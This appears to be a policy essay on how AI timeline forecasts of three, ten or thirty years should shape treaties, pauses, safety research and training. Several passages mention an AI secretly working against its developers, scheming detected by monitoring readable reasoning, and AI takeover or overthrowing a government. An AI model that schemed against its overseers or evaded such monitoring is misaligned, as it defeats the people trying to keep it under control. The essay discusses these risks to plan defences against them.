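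Critics of any agreement fear that the other side would sign and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Supporters of verification can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014 and withdrew from it in 2019.

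## How short and long timelines change the choices

A verified agreement between the United States and China could take years to negotiate. That may be too slow, depending on when advanced AI arrives, and in November 2026 well-informed people's estimates of that date still differed by more than a decade.

### Forecasts in late 2026

In August, members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates for fully automated coding between 2027 and 2030, based mainly on three methods. One method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that AI could replace the engineers once uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months,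 and points to May 2028. The group's corrected reading of surveys of Anthropic's staff gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

Even in this group, some members thought automated coding might take much longer. Brendan Halstead gave it a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't cover a slowdown by governments or companies.

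Forecasts can also change a lot in a few months. Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

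All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They published quickly and warned of possible errors. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

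In the same week, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that his timeline had shortened over the previous three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Mathematicians want more than proofs of a long list of conjectures, but AI companies mostly want to know which training methods work, and they can test that. Patel therefore expects AI's skill at well-defined problems to matter even more in AI research than in mathematics.

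Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-founder of Mechanize, thinks short timelines are less likely than Kokotajlo does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving its own software many times over with a roughly fixed supply of chips.

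### AGI soon, effects late

Some people expect powerful AI soon but think society will change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations adapt. For example, AI might find drugs faster, but clinical trials could still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If most useful AI research is open-ended, Patel's argument from mathematics is weaker.

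The researcher Ajeya Cotra suspects that this combination explains much of the disagreement about policy. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she asks readers to imagine that AI automates all the intellectual work in physical science and engineering in 2028, and to guess how many years of progress at the old pace each calendar year would bring. People who expect a fast takeoff think centuries' worth of technology could arrive within months, and those who expect a slow one think it would take years. Many sceptics think the pace would barely change.

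Two people who both say "AGI in 2028" can therefore disagree completely about a slowdown. One expects AGI to speed up progress so much that an extra year could let society absorb the technology it would otherwise have had in 2100 before facing that of 2200. The other expects AGI to be a useful product and thinks a slowdown would delay it by a year.

Different policies also depend on different dates. A rule against stealing models has to be in force before a company trains one that a rival would want to steal. A programme to retrain workers has to be ready when firms start replacing them, which may be much later. Someone who expects AGI in three years and its economic effects in twenty should hurry with the theft rule and can take more time over the retraining programme.

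### Probability times leverage

People who don't know which timeline is true still have to divide their money and staff between preparing for each. A common method is to multiply each timeline's probability by its leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if that timeline turns out to be true. In the invented example below, a timeline is the time until AI can fully automate AI research.

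| Timeline | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 21% |
| Ten years | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | 57% |
| Thirty years | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 21% |

The shares assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the effort on a timeline adds the same benefit. The value of one more unit of effort on a timeline is then its product in the fourth column divided by the effort already devoted to it. At the best split, this value is equal for all three timelines, because otherwise moving effort from one to another would increase the total benefit. Each timeline's share of the effort is therefore its product divided by 1.4, the sum of the three products.

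If returns did not diminish, the whole budget should go to the ten-year case. If the value of an extra unit of effort fell with the square of the effort already spent, the ten-year case would get only 45 percent. Someone who changed the probabilities of the three cases to 60, 30 and 10 percent after the November forecasts would give those cases 46, 46 and 8 percent of the budget.

These are shares of all the effort people will ever spend, not of this year's effort. Work for the three-year case has to happen now, while much of the work for the thirty-year case can wait until people know whether they have that long. This is a strong argument for working on short timelines first, but it fails for work whose steps have to happen one after another, such as building a research field, because nobody can compress twenty years of it into the last two.

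Waiting can also give resources time to grow. The effective altruism community, which has funded much of the work on AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, it would be between 2.6 and 9.3 times as large after ten years.

### Which timelines have the most leverage

People often argue that preparing for short timelines has more leverage because the danger is greater and fewer people will have time to work on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but argues that leverage also depends on how good the future would be if the effort succeeded. Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a small group of people would then seize power anyway.

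Forethought, a research group, distinguishes preventing an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the expected value of the future without one. The value of improving that future, for example by preventing coups carried out with AI, is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no AI takeover happens.

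To compare futures, two of its researchers estimated the chances of getting past four further obstacles if AI does not take over. One gave these figures for AI research becoming fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045:

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Then avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% |
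| Then having enough people with good values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Then avoiding failures to reflect well or to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

For the first row for 2027, the researcher estimated an 85 percent chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage over every other country and, if it does, a 22 percent chance of a coup. China has a 10 percent chance of gaining such an advantage, which would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time. The two scenarios together give a risk of about 24 percent.

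The other researcher was far more pessimistic about values, and got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Both estimated that the 2035 future was the most valuable. Someone trying to prevent a takeover would therefore do better to plan for 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29 percent more than in 2035 on the first set of estimates, or 54 percent more on the second. For example, if they could lower the risk by one percentage point in 2035, they would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027.

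Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, but funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train staff. With more time, funders might even be able to pay for AI systems to do research, which they could add far faster than human researchers. Work on improving futures in which no takeover happens probably has the most leverage if advanced AI is more than ten years away, because a takeover is then less likely to undo it.

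The numbers are fragile. The first researcher's percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.16, slightly more than the 0.14 Forethought gives. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers view China, which they expect to have more influence if AI arrives later. If Chinese dominance carried the same risk of extreme concentration of power as American dominance, the first row would rise from 79 percent in 2027 to 94 percent in 2045. Forethought says it could easily have reached a different ranking on another day and considers the method more important than the results.

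A person's optimism can also decide which timeline deserves attention. Suppose the three timelines, from shortest to longest, have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, and an optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 40, 5 and 1 percent. About 84 percent of the total risk then comes from the three-year case, so the optimist should concentrate on it. A pessimist who puts the risks at 99, 90 and 50 percent finds that 78 percent of the chance of survival comes from the thirty-year case, and may prefer to improve the odds there. These totals are only a rough guide, because the right choice depends on how far more work would change each risk.

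Several other considerations are harder to quantify. AI that arrives soon is easier to predict, because today's companies will probably build it with something like today's methods. Safety researchers already work at those companies, but many of them are young and will have more influence in ten years. Someone who thinks the current US government is unlikely to regulate AI may also do more good by preparing for the next one.

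### Three, ten and thirty years compared

| | About three years | About ten years | About thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release policy | Give vetted defenders early access and restrict companies' internal use | Release in stages and study the effects of each model before the next | Regulate each use separately, as with medicines and cars |
| Pauses | Pause or slow down soon, using rules that need little preparation | Agree on danger thresholds and try out moderate slowdowns | Keep training, but build the ability to stop later |
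| Treaties | Seek a rough US–China deal based on counting chips | Develop and test better inspections while few companies make advanced chips | Build institutions that outlast today's governments and companies |
| Safety research | Make existing methods work on the next few models | Develop new methods and test them on successive models | Invest in basic theory that doesn't depend on today's methods |
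| Training new people | Move experienced engineers and officials into safety work | Train students and support junior politicians | Change textbooks and university courses |
| Social resilience | Fix software, prepare for pandemics and plan for emergencies | Expand retraining and speed up clinical trials | Reform taxes, schools and courts as work changes |

Gradual deployment is far more useful on longer timelines. If a developer releases a major model every four months, it has nine releases left in three years, 30 in ten years and 90 in thirty. A year-long study of how a model affected schools could inform 87 of those releases in the thirty-year case, but only six in the three-year case.

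### If about three years remain

The best-known attempt to plan for a very short timeline is *What's the short timeline plan?* by AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2025). He considered it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027, and found that nobody had a plan detailed enough for the stakes.

Hobbhahn's plan has two minimum goals. Companies must protect their models and most important research secrets from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against them. To achieve the second goal, companies would keep using models that reason in words people can read, provided those words reflect how the model reaches its decisions. Other AI systems would monitor the reasoning for signs of scheming. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, which is the plan's main attraction when time is short.

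One reader replied to Hobbhahn that the plan was broadly right but too gloomy, because it treated catastrophe as very likely if any of its essential steps were missing. Another objected that the plan assumed governments would stay out. A plan that relied on the US government would focus on oversight, security and restraining the race between companies. The second objection had become more important by the summer of 2026, because the government had held up models from two companies.

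Lifland and colleagues say Hobbhahn's goals were still unmet almost two years later. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and China could probably steal the method for training one. They therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence within a year that is powerful enough to overthrow the government.

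Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. If his 20 percent estimate is right, a pause now would still have a substantial chance of providing extra time during the most dangerous period, but it would more likely come years too early. By the time the danger arrived, the pause might have ended and the public might be less willing to accept another.

A treaty on this timeline would have to rely on things inspectors can already count, such as chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises the AI Futures Project's proposal, under which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centres that both could audit. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about timelines but agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

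If advanced AI is three years away, recruiting school pupils makes little sense, because they would still be students when others made the critical decisions. An engineer who already knows how to secure a data centre could be useful within weeks.

### If the change takes decades

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks their argument into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws slowly change to make full use of them. Developers need lessons from real use to improve the next generation, so the slow later stages also hold back the earlier ones.

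Learning in the world can take much longer than learning in a laboratory. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of play against itself, whereas driverless cars took decades because engineers had to learn from real roads. Skipping this stage is risky. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

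If most AI develops this way, gradual deployment is close to what would happen anyway. A hospital regulator could require trials of a diagnostic tool without slowing AI for translators. There would be little reason to stop training stronger models, and the most useful work would be to improve the institutions through which AI spreads.

The rapid progress of 2026 counts against part of this argument. AI proved famous mathematical conjectures without businesses having to adopt it first, and AI companies can test many research ideas on their own computers. In a more recent essay with Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put less weight on slow progress in capabilities and more on slow change in society. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

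Second Thoughts points out that the optimistic outcome also depends on companies choosing to keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to do so because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. But if AI becomes reliable enough that supervision seems like a waste of money, companies may remove it. Even people who expect slow change therefore have a reason to support rules on human oversight.

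Research that takes decades is worth starting only if timelines are long. Sarah Constantin (2015), in *AI timelines and strategies*, assumed that a basic research programme on AI safety would take 10 to 20 years. The programme would be almost pointless if strong AI were ten years away, worthwhile if it were 50 years away, and could wait if it were more than 100 years away. Constantin mostly planned for AI in the middle or late 21st century, when the leading companies would probably be new ones, so she thought influencing the technology companies of 2015 mattered much less than developing a theory of AI safety and getting it into textbooks.

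### Between the two

In August, the philosopher Toby Ord thought transformative AI was probably about a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Ten years once counted as very soon. According to Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), a "short" timeline before ChatGPT meant 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next 30. Over five years, average forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, shortened from about 50 years to about five.

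Ten years is enough time for many measures that three years would rule out. A student could complete a doctorate and lead a research team, and a candidate for a state legislature could reach national office. Forethought lists outreach to students and support for junior politicians as work that would achieve much more by 2035 than by 2027. Governments could also develop the inspection technology that does not yet exist and try out a slowdown before they urgently needed one.

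More time could also make a treaty harder to negotiate. China may learn to make advanced chips on its own, which would weaken US export controls and bring more factories under Chinese control. Forethought thinks that China and the United States are about equally likely to lead by 2045. If negotiators wait for better verification, they may have more to verify, and the United States may have less to offer in return. Work on a treaty should probably start early even if advanced AI is ten years away.

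Over a ten-year timeline, AI progress might also stall for several years. Investors could then lose interest, and today's front-runners could fall behind. Safety groups that depended on shares in AI companies would lose money in that case, although they would have more time to do their work.

### Choices that hold up on every timeline

Some measures are useful whether AI arrives in three years or thirty:

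- Protecting models from theft preserves a front-runner's lead in the near case, and keeps dangerous tools away from criminals in every case.
- Outside evaluators and incident reports help people recognise a rapid acceleration, or confirm that none is happening.
- Readable reasoning lets developers detect dangerous plans now and makes ordinary faults easier to find. Ord wants an immediate ban on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.
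- Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics reduce harm from people as well as from AI.
- Research on verification supports an early treaty, and a later one would need it too.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want it to be central because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what a developer can achieve by making its own model safe. The economics writer Noah Smith has also grown sceptical that the AI safety debate should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near, as he explains in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026).

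But a measure that works in every scenario is not always the best use of the next dollar. Ord says a common mistake is to choose the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact. The next table gives invented scores for how well four plans would turn out.

| Plan | Three years | Ten years | Thirty years | Average at 30/40/30% | Average at 60/30/10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
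| Specialised for three years | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4.9 | **7.3** |
| Specialised for ten years | 2 | 10 | 5 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| Specialised for thirty years | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Works fairly well on all three | 6 | 7 | 6 | **6.4** | 6.3 |

The general plan is best when the timelines are about equally likely, and it always scores within four points of the best plan for the timeline that turns out to be true. When the three-year timeline becomes much more likely, specialising in it gives a better average score, despite the risk of scoring 1.

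A field can divide its effort between short and long timelines more easily than one person can. An employee of a leading AI company is much better placed than a 16-year-old to work on the scenario where advanced AI arrives in three years, even if they agree about every probability. The field should therefore look at how its total effort is divided before asking everyone to follow the latest forecast.

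### The cost of preparing for the wrong timeline

Preparing for advanced AI to take thirty years when it takes three is a more dangerous mistake than the reverse. Students would still be in school, the treaty would still be a draft, and it would be too late to do the missing work. The textbooks Constantin wanted in 2015 would still have been useful, but anyone who followed advice from that year to ignore the leading technology companies would have missed years of possible influence at Google, which is still at the frontier.

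If people prepare for advanced AI to arrive in three years and it takes thirty, they have time to recover. Forethought notes that direct work on short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems. But people who have abandoned their degrees or spent their savings cannot easily return to where they were, and a movement that spends all its money by 2029 has none left to invest.

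False alarms also reduce trust. If safety researchers persuade a government to impose an expensive emergency pause and the danger they expected does not appear, officials may ignore the next warning. Researchers can limit the damage by publishing probabilities instead of single dates, and by saying in advance what evidence would justify lifting the pause.

Measures that would do more harm in a false alarm should require more evidence. Fixing software flaws would waste little, because the flaws are real either way. A pause would delay medicines and may use up part of a country's lead, while a badly enforced global ban could be hard to reverse. A government that gave the three-year case only a 20 percent chance could reasonably start fixing software immediately and prepare for a pause without yet starting one.

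Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work if AI arrives in 2027 and include a fallback in case it takes longer. The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, so a slowdown would push the predicted dates back. If governments acted on a three-year forecast and gained seven years by slowing down, they would need the students, inspectors and institutions that the three-year plan had left out.
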